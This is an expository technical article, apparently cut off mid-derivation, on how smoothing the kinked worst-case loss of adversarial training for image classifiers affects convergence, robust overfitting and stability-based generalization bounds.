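# Smoothing the Non-Smooth Adversarial Loss: Effects on Optimisation and Generalization

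## What are adversarial training and a smooth loss?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in their inputs. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a set of examples. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss on the nearby version of each example where the loss is highest. Most research on it studies image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to see can produce a wrong label.

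The slope of an ordinary loss often changes gradually as the parameters move. The worst-case loss can have kinks, points where the slope jumps, because the most damaging change to an input can switch abruptly from one to another. Much of the theory about how fast training converges and how well the finished model does on new data assumes a loss without kinks. Smoothing replaces the kinked loss with a nearby one that has none.

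### The adversarial loss and one step of training

Write θ for the model's parameters and z for an example, which consists of an input x and its correct label y. The ordinary loss g(θ; z) measures the model's error on that example as it stands. The adversarial loss is the largest ordinary loss within reach of an attacker:

h(θ; z) = max g(θ; z′) over all z′ with ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ε

The perturbation radius ε limits how far the attacker may move the input, while the label stays the same. For images, distance is usually the largest change to any pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm of the change).

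Adversarial training looks for the θ that minimises the average of h over the data. It therefore nests an inner maximisation over perturbations inside an outer minimisation over parameters. This form goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work of the 1930s and 1940s. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) built their approach to robust deep networks around it. Newer work such as *SORA* (2026), a more efficient method for adversarial training, still starts from it.

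For a large network, nobody can find the inner maximum exactly at a cost that training could bear. The usual substitute is projected gradient descent, or PGD, an attack that climbs the loss in small steps. One step of adversarial training then goes as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of g with respect to the image. Its sign at each pixel gives the direction that raises the loss. Move every pixel by a fixed amount s in that direction, and pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit. In symbols, x ← Π[x + s · sign(∇ₓ g(θ; x, y))], where Π stands for the pulling back. Repeat this several times.
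3. Compute the gradient of g with respect to the parameters at the attacked example, here z_adv, and update θ ← θ − α∇g(θ; z_adv). The number α is the step size, or learning rate.

Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of size 2 with ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Both values are on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. Each parameter update therefore needs seven extra gradient computations before the one used in ordinary training.

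PGD finds a high point of the loss, but not necessarily the highest. The same researchers restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They acknowledge that isolated higher peaks could still exist, but attacks that rely on gradients seem unlikely to find them. The possible gap between PGD's result and the true maximum matters when reading the theory, because theorems about h mostly assume the exact maximum, while experiments use PGD.

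Adversarial training makes networks more resistant to attack, but the protection is incomplete. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ordinarily trained network classified 99.2% of test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple one-step attack. An adversarially trained network got 95.6% right against a one-step attack and 89.3% against the strongest version of PGD in the study. On CIFAR-10, which proved much harder, an adversarially trained network got 87.3% right on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

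### Lipschitz, smooth, convex

Two functions of a single parameter θ illustrate the difference between smooth and non-smooth losses. Both θ² and |θ| have their minimum at zero, but the graph of θ² is a rounded bowl and the graph of |θ| is a V.

A function f is L-Lipschitz if |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L‖u − v‖ for all u and v, so its steepness is at most L. The V is 1-Lipschitz, but the bowl is not Lipschitz on the whole line because its slope, 2θ, grows without bound.

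Smoothness puts the same kind of limit on the gradient. A function is β-smooth if it has a gradient everywhere and ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖. The bowl is smooth with β = 2. The V is not smooth for any β, because its slope jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, so the gradient changes by 2 over an arbitrarily short distance.

A convex function never rises above the straight line between any two points on its graph. The bowl and the V are both convex, so a convex function can have kinks. A smooth function can also be non-convex. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, give the non-convex example θ² + 3 sin²θ, whose second derivative stays between −4 and 8, so it is smooth with β = 8. The losses of deep networks are not convex either. Theorems that assume convexity therefore describe simpler models, and their relevance to deep learning rests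 on analogy and experiment.

At a kink there is no gradient to follow, and optimisers use a subgradient instead. For a convex function, this is any v for which f(u) ≥ f(θ) + ⟨v, u − θ⟩ holds for every u. In one dimension, v is the slope of a line that touches the graph at θ and nowhere rises above it. Where the function has a gradient, that gradient is the only subgradient. At the bottom of the V every number from −1 to 1 qualifies. (Non-convex functions need a local version of the definition.)

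### Why the step size matters

Smoothness makes gradient descent predictable. If f is β-smooth, its value after a move from θ to u satisfies

f(u) ≤ f(θ) + ⟨∇f(θ), u − θ⟩ + (β/2)‖u − θ‖²

The first two terms on the right are the prediction from the current slope, and the third bounds how far curvature can make the loss differ from that prediction. For the gradient step u = θ − α∇f(θ), Garrigos and Gower show that the loss changes by at most −α(1 − αβ/2)‖∇f(θ)‖². If α ≤ 1/β, the bracket is at least one half, so every step lowers the loss by at least (α/2)‖∇f(θ)‖². The argument doesn't require convexity, but on a non-convex loss it guarantees only progress towards points where the gradient is zero, which need not be where the loss is lowest.

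The limit on α can be relaxed, because the bracket stays positive for any α below 2/β. Weissmann (2026) states the convergence theorem for that whole range in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*. On the bowl, one step turns θ into (1 − 2α)θ. A step size of 1/4 halves the distance to the minimum each time, and 1/2, which is 1/β, reaches the minimum in one step. At α = 1, which is 2/β, the parameter alternates between θ and −θ forever, and with any larger step size it diverges.

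On the V, the size of the slope is 1 everywhere except at the bottom, so a step with fixed α always covers the same distance. If θ starts at 0.25 and α = 0.1, it moves to 0.15, then 0.05, then −0.05, then back to 0.05, and never gets closer. A smaller α makes the bouncing smaller but doesn't stop it. θ reaches the minimum only if it starts at an exact multiple of α. On the bowl, the gradient shrinks near the minimum, so the steps get shorter without any change to α. *Discrete graphical models* (2020) illustrates this contrast with the same kind of picture.

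The remedy is to shrink α over time. Weissmann gives a popular condition that the step sizes should add up to infinity, so that the parameter can still travel any distance, while their squares add up to a finite number. Another approach is to choose a fixed α based on the planned number of steps T and average the parameters visited along the way. For convex functions, the error of that average falls like 1/√T, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023). The error of gradient descent on a smooth convex loss falls faster, like 1/T. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes ten times as many steps on the smooth loss and a hundred times as many on the kinked one.

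That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of smoothness because it assumes exact gradients over all the data. In practice, training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from one example or a small batch. In the convex bounds that Garrigos and Gower collect for SGD, the number of steps needed grows with the inverse square of the target error whether or not the loss is smooth. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) likewise notes that assuming the adversarial loss is smooth does not improve the convergence rate of SGD on a convex problem. Any benefit of smoothing for SGD on convex problems must therefore come from constant factors or from how the model performs on new data.

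### From training data to new data

Let R(θ) be the expected adversarial loss on a fresh example, and Rₛ(θ) the average adversarial loss on a training set S of n examples. Training can only lower the second, while the user cares about the first. Call the trained parameters θ̂, the best possible parameters for the training set θ̄, and the best possible parameters for fresh data θ⋆. The excess risk, R(θ̂) − R(θ⋆), is the distance between what training achieved and what it could at best have achieved. Xiao and colleagues split it into four parts:

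R(θ̂) − R(θ⋆) = [R(θ̂) − Rₛ(θ̂)] + [Rₛ(θ̂) − Rₛ(θ̄)] + [Rₛ(θ̄) − Rₛ(θ⋆)] + [Rₛ(θ⋆) − R(θ⋆)]

The third bracket cannot be positive, because θ̄ minimizes the training loss by definition. The fourth averages to zero over random training sets, because θ⋆ does not depend on the sample. The expected excess risk is therefore at most the expected sum of the first two. The first is the generalization gap, the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. The second is the optimisation error, the amount by which the training loss is still above its minimum when training stops. A change to the loss can reduce one and increase the other, so claims about smoothing need to be checked against both.

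The optimisation error comes from convergence theory of the kind above. For the generalization gap, a common tool is uniform stability, which bounds how much an algorithm's result can change when someone replaces a single training example. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, define it for randomised algorithms such as SGD. Applied to the adversarial loss, the definition makes an algorithm A κ-uniformly stable if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in at most one example, and for every possible test example z,

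E[h(A(S); z) − h(A(S′); z)] ≤ κ

where A(S) stands for the parameters that A produces from S and the average runs over the algorithm's own random choices. Hardt and colleagues prove that the expected generalization gap of such an algorithm is at most κ in size.

An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same parameters is perfectly stable, with κ = 0. Its generalization gap is zero on average, but its predictions are useless, so stability is useful only when the optimisation error is also small. The theorem guarantees a small gap when κ is small, but a large κ doesn't imply a large gap. An argument that adversarial training is unstable is therefore weaker evidence about how well it generalizes than measuring its performance on test data.

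### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 against PGD with ε = 8/255 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). They cut the learning rate to a tenth after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. The share of attacked test images that the network misclassified fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the error on attacked training images kept falling. This is robust overfitting, in which further training makes the model better at resisting attacks on training images but worse at resisting attacks on new ones.

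The error on unaltered test images fell slightly, from 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint to 13.4% at the end, so someone who tracked only ordinary accuracy would not have noticed a problem. Robust overfitting also occurred on three other image datasets. On one of them, ImageNet, the error on unaltered test images rose as well in the run against ℓ∞ attacks, from 37.0% at the most robust checkpoint to 50.5% at the end.

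The simplest remedy is to stop training early and keep the checkpoint that does best on held-out data. Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large parameters and two kinds of data augmentation, but none clearly beat early stopping alone. Only early stopping combined with many extra unlabelled images did. Early stopping is therefore a demanding baseline for smoothing, because an improvement over the final checkpoint of a long run may be no larger than early stopping alone would give. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure mode of adversarial training, with early stopping and averaging parameters over training as partial remedies.

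Xing, Song and Cheng, in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, attribute the poor stability of adversarial training to the kinks in the loss and propose adding random noise during training to avoid them. If they are right, a smoother loss should narrow the gap between training and test performance. But smoothing changes the loss and may move its minimum. Random noise also makes the gradients less accurate, and some smoothing methods need many more gradient computations per step. Does removing the kinks make robust models easier to train, or improve their performance on new data, enough to outweigh these drawbacks?

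## Why does a maximum over perturbations make the loss non-smooth?

For any fixed perturbation, the loss is as smooth a function of the parameters θ as g is. At each θ, the adversarial loss h equals the largest value among all these functions. Its graph can therefore switch from one function's curve to another's where the two cross, and the slope usually jumps there. Because the attacker chooses from a continuous range, the worst perturbation can instead shift gradually as θ changes, and then h stays smooth.

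### A worked example

Take a model with one parameter that predicts y as θx, and use the squared loss g = (θx − y)². The training set has a single example with x = 1 and y = 1, and the attacker may move x by up to ε = 0.5, so anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. With a perturbation δ, the prediction error becomes θ − 1 + θδ. The attacker maximises its size by choosing δ = 0.5 or δ = −0.5, whichever moves the error further from zero. This gives

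h(θ) = (|θ − 1| + 0.5|θ|)²

| Range of θ | Worst input | h(θ) | Slope of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ < 0 | 1.5 | (1 − 1.5θ)² | −3(1 − 1.5θ) |
| 0 < θ < 1 | 0.5 | (1 − 0.5θ)² | −(1 − 0.5θ) |
| θ > 1 | 1.5 | (1.5θ − 1)² | 3(1.5θ − 1) |

At θ = 0 the slope jumps from −3 to −1, and at θ = 1 it jumps from −0.5 to 1.5. The first kink occurs because the model's output at θ = 0 does not depend on its input, so every perturbation gives the same loss. The second occurs because the model at θ = 1 fits the example exactly, so the inputs 0.5 and 1.5 produce errors of the same size in opposite directions, and both maximise the loss.

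The slope of h is negative everywhere to the left of θ = 1 and positive everywhere to the right, so the minimum of h is at the second kink. The ordinary loss has its minimum at the same place, but its slope there is zero. The slope of h is at most −0.5 on the left and at least 1.5 on the right. Gradient descent with a fixed step size therefore keeps jumping across the minimum, as it does on the V.

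### Danskin's theorem

The general rule for the slope of a maximum comes from J. M. Danskin, who studied the allocation of weapons in the 1960s. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, states its conditions. The set of allowed perturbations must be closed and bounded. The loss g must be continuous in the parameters and the input together, and differentiable in the parameters for every allowed input, with a gradient that is also continuous in both. Convexity isn't necessary. If Z*(θ) is the set of worst inputs at θ, the slope of h in a direction d is

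Dh(θ; d) = max ⟨∇g(θ; z*), d⟩ over all z* in Z*(θ)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. If there is only one worst input z*, then h has a gradient at θ, and ∇h(θ) = ∇g(θ; z*).

This formula needs no term for the change in z* as θ changes, because z* is already the attacker's best available choice and adjusting it slightly gains nothing to first order. The theorem justifies the last step of adversarial training, which computes the parameter gradient as though the attacked example were fixed.

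When several inputs tie for the worst loss, the slope can depend on the direction in which θ moves. If g is convex in θ, the subgradients of h are all the weighted averages of the gradients at the worst inputs. In the worked example, the gradient at an input x′ is 2x′(θx′ − 1). At θ = 1 the two worst inputs give −0.5 and 1.5, so every number between these is a subgradient. This range includes zero, which confirms that θ = 1 is the minimum. At θ = 0 all inputs from 0.5 to 1.5 tie, and their gradients fill the range from −3 to −1. A tie produces a kink only if the tied inputs have different parameter gradients.

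Finding every worst input would take a lot of computation, but in the convex case one is enough for a valid subgradient, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) notes. However, it must be a true maximiser. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and colleagues (2023) give an example where an attack that stops too early halts training. The loss is max(θx′, 0)², and the attacker picks x′ between −1 and 1. At θ = 1 the worst input is x′ = 1, and the slope of h is 2. But the loss is flat at x′ = 0, so a gradient-based attack that starts there doesn't move. The parameter gradient at that input is also zero, so θ doesn't move either. A random start wouldn't reliably solve the problem, since the loss is zero and flat for every negative x′, half of the range.

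### Following one worst input can raise the loss

In an appendix to their 2017 paper, Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from Danskin's theorem. They stated that if z* is any worst input and v = ∇g(θ; z*) is nonzero, then −v is a descent direction for h, so a small enough step along it lowers the adversarial loss. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues gave a counterexample in which a step against the gradient at an optimal adversarial example raises the loss, even with a smaller learning rate.

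The mistake is to infer that h falls along −v because it rises along v. By Danskin's formula, h does rise along v, since z* alone contributes a slope of ‖v‖². It would then fall along −v if it were smooth, but at a kink a function can rise in both directions. Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, illustrates this with the maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1, which is |θ|. At θ = 0 the attacker may choose δ = 1, which gives a gradient of 1. A descent step of size α then moves θ to −α and raises the loss from 0 to α.

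That example is at a minimum, where no direction could lower the loss, but the same failure can happen where some direction would. Let the loss be θ₁ + 2δθ₂ with δ between −1 and 1, so its maximum over δ is h = θ₁ + 2|θ₂|. At (0, 0) every δ gives the same loss. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is (1, 2), and a step of size α leads to (−α, −2α). This raises h from 0 to 3α because the model is now more vulnerable to δ = −1. If the attack returns δ = −1 instead, the gradient is (1, −2), and the loss rises just as much. The average of the two gradients takes both attacks into account. It is (1, 0), and a step against it lowers the loss by α.

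Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction, applies this principle by computing several adversarial examples for the same input and combining their gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method as using a finite number of worst inputs to approximate the steepest direction over the full set, which may be infinite.

Exact ties are rare in practice. A Lipschitz function has a gradient almost everywhere, so a randomly chosen θ almost never lies on a kink. But near a kink, a step along the negative gradient lowers the loss only if the step is short. In the two-parameter example, starting from θ₂ = 0.01, any step size above about 0.013 carries the parameters so far across the kink that the loss rises.

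On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that their method increased robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages and was more stable. But PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the signals inside a network. They report that current theory cannot explain why. In lecture notes, Cevher concludes that the lack of a descent direction doesn't seem to matter in practice. So although the counterexample corrects the theory behind adversarial training, it is weak evidence that kinks cause problems in deep networks.

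### Linear regression and the choice of norm

With d parameters and a prediction θᵀx, the adversarial squared loss for one example still has an exact formula. Let r = θᵀx − y be the error on the unperturbed input, also called the residual. A perturbation δ changes the error by θᵀδ, and the attacker can always choose its sign to match that of r. The result is

h(θ) = (|r| + ε‖θ‖*)²

where ‖θ‖* is the largest value of θᵀδ over perturbations of size 1. This quantity depends on how the attacker's budget measures size. For ℓ2 attacks, which limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, it is the Euclidean length of θ. For ℓ∞ attacks, it is the sum of the absolute values of θ's coordinates. For ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of the changes, it is the largest of those absolute values.

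The term |r| produces a kink wherever the residual is zero, whichever norm the attacker uses. Xing and colleagues identify both this kink and the one at θ = 0. They trace the first to overfitting: once the model fits a training example almost perfectly, the attacker has no preferred direction, and the computed attack becomes unstable. The norm itself adds further kinks, which Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis*, compare:

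| Attack | Kinks that the norm adds |
|---|---|
| ℓ2 | θ = 0 |
| ℓ∞ | Wherever any coordinate of θ is zero |
| ℓ1 | Wherever two or more coordinates tie for the largest absolute value |

In two dimensions, the ℓ2 norm has a kink at a single point, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms each have kinks along a pair of crossing lines. Training against all three attacks at once combines the kinks from both pairs of lines.

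The formula also gives the size of the jumps. At zero residual, the gradient of one example's loss jumps by 4ε‖θ‖* times the length of x. Training averages the loss over n examples, so this jump shrinks by a factor of n unless the model fits many examples exactly at the same parameters. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the slope along a coordinate of θ jumps by 4ε(|r| + ε‖θ‖*) when that coordinate crosses zero. Averaging doesn't shrink this kink, because it is in the same place for every example and the jumps all have the same sign. In the worked example both expressions equal 2, which matches the jumps in the table.

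### A limit on the jumps

For neural networks there is no such formula, but a bound on the jumps is available. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, assume that the ordinary loss is Lipschitz in θ and that its parameter gradient changes gradually in both arguments:

‖∇g(θ₁; z) − ∇g(θ₂; z)‖ ≤ L_θ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

‖∇g(θ; z₁) − ∇g(θ; z₂)‖ ≤ L_z‖z₁ − z₂‖

Let z₁ be a worst input at θ₁, and z₂ a worst input at θ₂. The proof changes the parameters first and the input second:

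‖∇g(θ₁; z₁) − ∇g(θ₂; z₂)‖ ≤ ‖∇g(θ₁; z₁) − ∇g(θ₂; z₁)‖ + ‖∇g(θ₂; z₁) − ∇g(θ₂; z₂)‖

The first term on the right is at most L_θ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. The second is at most L_z‖z₁ − z₂‖, and since both inputs lie within ε of the original example, they are at most 2ε apart. Any subgradients v₁ of h at θ₁ and v₂ of h at θ₂ therefore satisfy

‖v₁ − v₂‖ ≤ L_θ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2L_zε

The bound also holds when several perturbed inputs tie for the highest loss. Every subgradient is then a weighted average of the gradients at those inputs, and since the bound holds for each pair of those gradients, it also holds for their averages.

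In their stability analysis, Xiao and colleagues turn this result into a definition. A function is η-approximately smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved, plus a constant η. The adversarial loss has this property with β = L_θ and η = 2L_zε. The definition reduces to ordinary smoothness when η is zero, and a larger η allows larger jumps in the gradient.

The constant η also weakens the guarantee for gradient descent. One step of size α changes an approximately smooth loss by at most

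−α(1 − αβ/2)‖∇h(θ)‖² + αη‖∇h(θ)‖

Apart from the term in η, this is the guarantee for a smooth loss. Because of that term, step sizes up to 1/β ensure progress only while the gradient is larger than 2η. Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for stochastic gradient descent. Their analysis can't show that the gradients of h shrink to zero, and only limits how often they are many times larger than L_zε.

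Liu and colleagues plot a one-parameter classifier for which the jump in slope grows with ε. The loss is log(1 + exp(θx)), and the clean input is x = 1. At θ = 0 the slope is x′/2 for an attacked input x′. The worst input switches from 1 − ε to 1 + ε as θ passes from negative to positive, so the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 for ε = 0.6 and from −0.1 to 1.1 for ε = 1.2. In both cases the jump equals ε, which matches the bound 2L_zε with L_z = 1/2, the value that applies at θ = 0.

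The larger radius also changes the solution. With ε = 0.6, the loss falls as θ becomes negative, so the model can still learn from the example. With ε = 1.2, the slopes on either side of θ = 0 have opposite signs and the minimum is at θ = 0, where the model gives every input the same output. Liu and colleagues prove that this happens for linear classifiers with any number of classes once ε is large enough. A large ε can therefore put a kink at a useless solution, and smoothing the kink would only make that solution easier to reach.

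### Kinks that only turn upwards

In the worked example the slope increases at both kinks. This is true of every kink that the maximum creates, provided g is smooth in θ. Smoothness with constant L_θ limits how quickly g can curve downwards, so adding (L_θ/2)‖θ‖² compensates for any downward curvature and makes the sum convex. The added term doesn't depend on the perturbation, so

h(θ) + (L_θ/2)‖θ‖² = max [g(θ; z′) + (L_θ/2)‖θ‖²] over all z′ with ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ε

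The right-hand side is convex because it is a maximum of convex functions. A function is called weakly convex if adding a quadratic of this kind makes it convex, so the adversarial loss is weakly convex even if g is not convex.

A weakly convex function can have V-shaped kinks but not upside-down ones. The constant L_θ is the same for every ε, so a larger perturbation radius may sharpen the kinks but doesn't increase how strongly the loss can curve downwards between them. Smoothing methods that replace a loss with its envelope rely on weak convexity.

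### When the worst perturbation moves gradually

The bound with 2L_zε assumes the worst case, in which an arbitrarily small change in θ sends the attack from one side of the allowed set to the other. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, object that an upper bound of this kind doesn't prove that h has kinks. If the worst input moves by at most C times the change in θ, the same two-step argument gives

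‖∇h(θ₁) − ∇h(θ₂)‖ ≤ (L_θ + C·L_z)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

so h is smooth. Whether it has kinks depends on how the attack responds to the parameters.

If the loss is strongly concave in the input, the worst-case input changes gradually with θ. A loss is μ-strongly concave in the input if it curves downwards with a curvature of at least μ in every direction, like a dome. It then has only one highest point over the allowed set, so ties cannot occur. When θ changes, the input gradient changes by at most a constant L_zθ times the change in θ. The highest point therefore moves by at most L_zθ/μ times the change in θ, a bound that gets smaller as the curvature μ increases. With this ratio as C, the adversarial loss is smooth with constant L_θ + L_z·L_zθ/μ.

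Real losses rarely have this dome shape. In the worked example, (θx′ − 1)² is convex in x′, so its highest point is always at one end of the interval and can jump to the other as θ changes. Xiao and colleagues note that neural network losses are not strongly concave in practice either. Some surrogate losses create the dome by subtracting a penalty that grows with the distance between x′ and the original input.

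Kanai and colleagues show that the worst-case input can sometimes change gradually with the parameters θ even when the loss is not concave in the perturbation. They study a linear classifier with the logistic loss, where y is 1 or −1 and the attack always lowers yθᵀx. Under ℓ2 attacks the worst input is x − yεθ/‖θ‖, which moves along a sphere around x as θ changes direction. The adversarial loss is smooth with constant L_θ + εL_z/θ_min as long as ‖θ‖ stays above some positive θ_min, so smoothness fails only at θ = 0.

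Under ℓ∞ attacks, the worst input is at a corner of a box, and the signs of θ's coordinates determine which corner. As long as no sign changes, the attack stays the same and h is as smooth as the ordinary loss. When a coordinate changes sign, the attack jumps by 2ε along that coordinate, even if θ changes only slightly. The ℓ∞ norm, which is the usual choice for images, is therefore the one that gives h more kinks.

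In linear regression, the squared loss penalises errors in both directions, so the attacker can switch from one direction to the other, which creates a kink at zero residual. This classifier has no such kink because the logistic loss increases in only one direction.

For general models, Kanai and colleagues find that h is locally smooth if the optimal attack lies strictly inside the allowed set. Under an ℓ2 constraint, they find the same for attacks on the boundary. Their argument relies on conditions that hold at a local maximum, so it describes how one peak of the loss moves but doesn't rule out a kink where two distant peaks tie for highest. The worked example has such a kink at θ = 1, and it also covers ℓ2 attacks, because ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks are identical in one dimension.

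Their analysis also implies that flattening the loss with respect to the input tends to increase the smoothness constant. In the strongly concave case, a flatter loss has a smaller μ, so its maximum moves further for the same change in θ. Since a robust model should have a loss that varies little under small input changes, making a model more robust may make the training problem less smooth.

### Kinks from ReLU units

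Many networks also have kinks unrelated to the attacker. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph has a kink at zero. These kinks remain at ε = 0, when adversarial training reduces to ordinary training. The worked example has no ReLU units, and both of its kinks come from the maximum.

The two sources also differ in the kinks they can produce. A single ReLU unit with input 1 and target 1 has the ordinary loss (1 − max(θ, 0))². Its slope is 0 for negative θ and drops to −2 just above zero, so this kink bends downwards. A maximum over smooth losses can't produce a kink like that, and the proof that h is weakly convex fails for networks like this one.

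Danskin's theorem also needs a more general form here, because g has no gradient at some parameters. Liang and colleagues give one that replaces each gradient with a set of generalised subgradients. It requires the loss to have well-behaved one-sided slopes, a condition that the downward kink above doesn't meet. The earlier bound is easier to adapt. Liu and colleagues add two constants for the jumps that ReLU units cause, D_θ when the parameters change and D_z when the input changes. The gradient of h then changes by at most

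L_θ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2L_zε + D_θ + D_z

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function eliminates D_θ and D_z, but the term 2L_zε remains.

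## Why would a non-smooth loss make a robust model generalize worse?

Stability theory links kinks in the loss to poor performance on new data because a kink can amplify a tiny difference between two training runs. Suppose two runs start from the same parameters and draw examples in the same order, but their training sets, S and S′, differ in one example. Let Δₜ be the distance between their parameters after t steps. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the parameters, the models' losses after the final step T differ by at most LΔ_T on any test example. Bounding the average of LΔ_T therefore bounds uniform stability, and so the expected generalization gap.

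### Smooth losses keep the runs together

With n training examples, each step of SGD has a 1/n chance of drawing the one that differs. When that happens, the two runs follow gradients of different losses. Each moves by at most αL, so the distance between them grows by at most 2αL. At all the other steps, both runs follow the gradient of the same loss, but from slightly different parameters.

Hardt and colleagues show that steps on a shared example can't push the runs apart if the loss f is convex and β-smooth and α is at most 2/β. Let u and v be the two runs' parameters, and let G = ∇f(u) − ∇f(v). After one step, the squared distance is

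‖u − v − αG‖² = ‖u − v‖² − 2α⟨G, u − v⟩ + α²‖G‖²

For a β-smooth convex function, ⟨G, u − v⟩ is at least ‖G‖²/β, so the last two terms add up to at most −α(2/β − α)‖G‖², which is never positive when α ≤ 2/β. For example, a step on θ² multiplies every distance by |1 − 2α|, which is at most 1 for α up to 1.

Only draws of the differing example can then separate the runs, and T steps include T/n of them on average. The average of Δ_T is at most 2LαT/n, which gives

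generalization gap ≤ 2L²αT/n

If the step size varies, the sum of the step sizes, Σα, replaces αT. The bound grows with longer training and shrinks with more data.

### Kinks can push them apart

Now suppose the loss is the V-shaped |θ|, the step size α is 0.1, and the two runs are at 0.01 and −0.01. The slopes there are 1 and −1, so one step on the same example moves the first run to −0.09 and the second to 0.09. This increases the distance between them from 0.02 to 0.18.

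The next step brings them back to 0.02, and with one parameter the separation caused by this kink never exceeds 2α. With many parameters, each step can cross a different kink and move the runs apart in a new direction. Perpendicular displacements don't cancel, so by Pythagoras' theorem, T of them with length s add up to a distance of s√T.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, prove that growth at this rate is the worst case. For a convex function with kinks, ⟨G, u − v⟩ is still never negative, so the middle term in the formula for the squared distance does no harm. The last term is at most 4L²α², because no subgradient is longer than L. After T steps on shared examples, the squared distance has grown by at most 4L²α²T. Including the steps on the differing example, the average distance satisfies

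average Δ_T ≤ 2Lα√T + 4LαT/n

The first term is new and doesn't contain n. However, the two runs are identical until SGD draws the differing example, and the chance that T random draws include it is at most T/n. A sharper version of the bound therefore multiplies the first term by T/n when T is smaller than n. Deep networks usually train for many passes over the data, so this factor usually makes no difference.

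A matching example shows that the √T term is unavoidable in general. Let the loss on every shared example be max(0, θ₁ − v, θ₂ − v, …), where v is a tiny positive number. The differing example has a loss with a small slope, so training on it raises all the coordinates slightly. The run without that example stays at zero. In the other run, the coordinates eventually exceed v, and a step then lowers the largest one by α. The next step lowers another, and so on. After T steps the runs are about α√T apart. The construction needs at least min(T, 1/α²) parameters.

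With the usual step size, the extra term makes the stability guarantee useless. A single pass takes T = n steps, so if α is proportional to 1/√n, α√T stays constant however large n is. Bassily and colleagues recover a good guarantee by taking n² much smaller steps. For a dataset of 50,000 images, that means 2.5 billion steps, or 50,000 passes, and Xing and colleagues call such a choice impractical.

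*Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) shows that the penalty can be real error on new data, not just a limitation of the proof. For the worst convex losses with kinks, the excess risk from the end of the second pass onwards is of order 1/(αT) + α√T. With α proportional to 1/√n, SGD achieves the best possible rate after one pass, but a second pass can raise the excess risk to a constant that more data doesn't reduce. On a smooth convex loss, the bound of Hardt and colleagues still guarantees an excess risk of order 1/√n after two passes. The construction that shows the harm has about 500 parameters per training example, so it concerns models that are large relative to their data.

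The same work also shows that stability bounds don't explain why the first pass works so well. After one pass, the model can do as well as possible on new data and still have a large gap between its two losses, because its training loss is higher than its loss on new data. The bounds become accurate from the second pass on.

### The attack alone can cause the penalty

These results apply to kinks of any origin. To isolate the attack, Xing and colleagues construct an ordinary loss that is convex and smooth, along with two datasets that differ in one example. They then calculate how far apart adversarial training drives the parameters. For some perturbation radius ε, the distance is at least of order

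min(1, T/n) · α√T + αT/n

Ordinary training on a smooth convex loss has no √T term, so taking the maximum over perturbations is enough to create one. The theorem shows this for some loss and some ε, not for every loss used in training. The researchers base their proposal to add noise during training on this theorem.

The analysis also covers attacks that fail to find the worst input. If the attack's error is at most Δε, the upper bound on the distance has an extra term proportional to Δε · Σα, so a weaker attack gives a weaker guarantee.

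Xing and colleagues take their upper bound from the result for general non-smooth losses. Xiao and colleagues object that this bound doesn't depend on ε. As ε approaches zero, adversarial training becomes ordinary training and the penalty should disappear, but Lα√T stays the same. The bound therefore can't explain why robust overfitting is mild for small perturbations and severe for large ones.

### A bound that grows with the perturbation radius

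Their alternative starts from η-approximate smoothness, which the adversarial loss satisfies with η = 2L_zε. It again assumes that the loss is convex, and it takes α to be at most 1/β. For a step where both runs use the same example, G is now the difference between the two runs' gradients of the adversarial loss.

If ‖G‖ is at most η, the step changes the distance by at most αη. If ‖G‖ is larger, a weaker form of the inequality for smooth functions still holds:

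⟨G, u − v⟩ ≥ (‖G‖ − η)²/β

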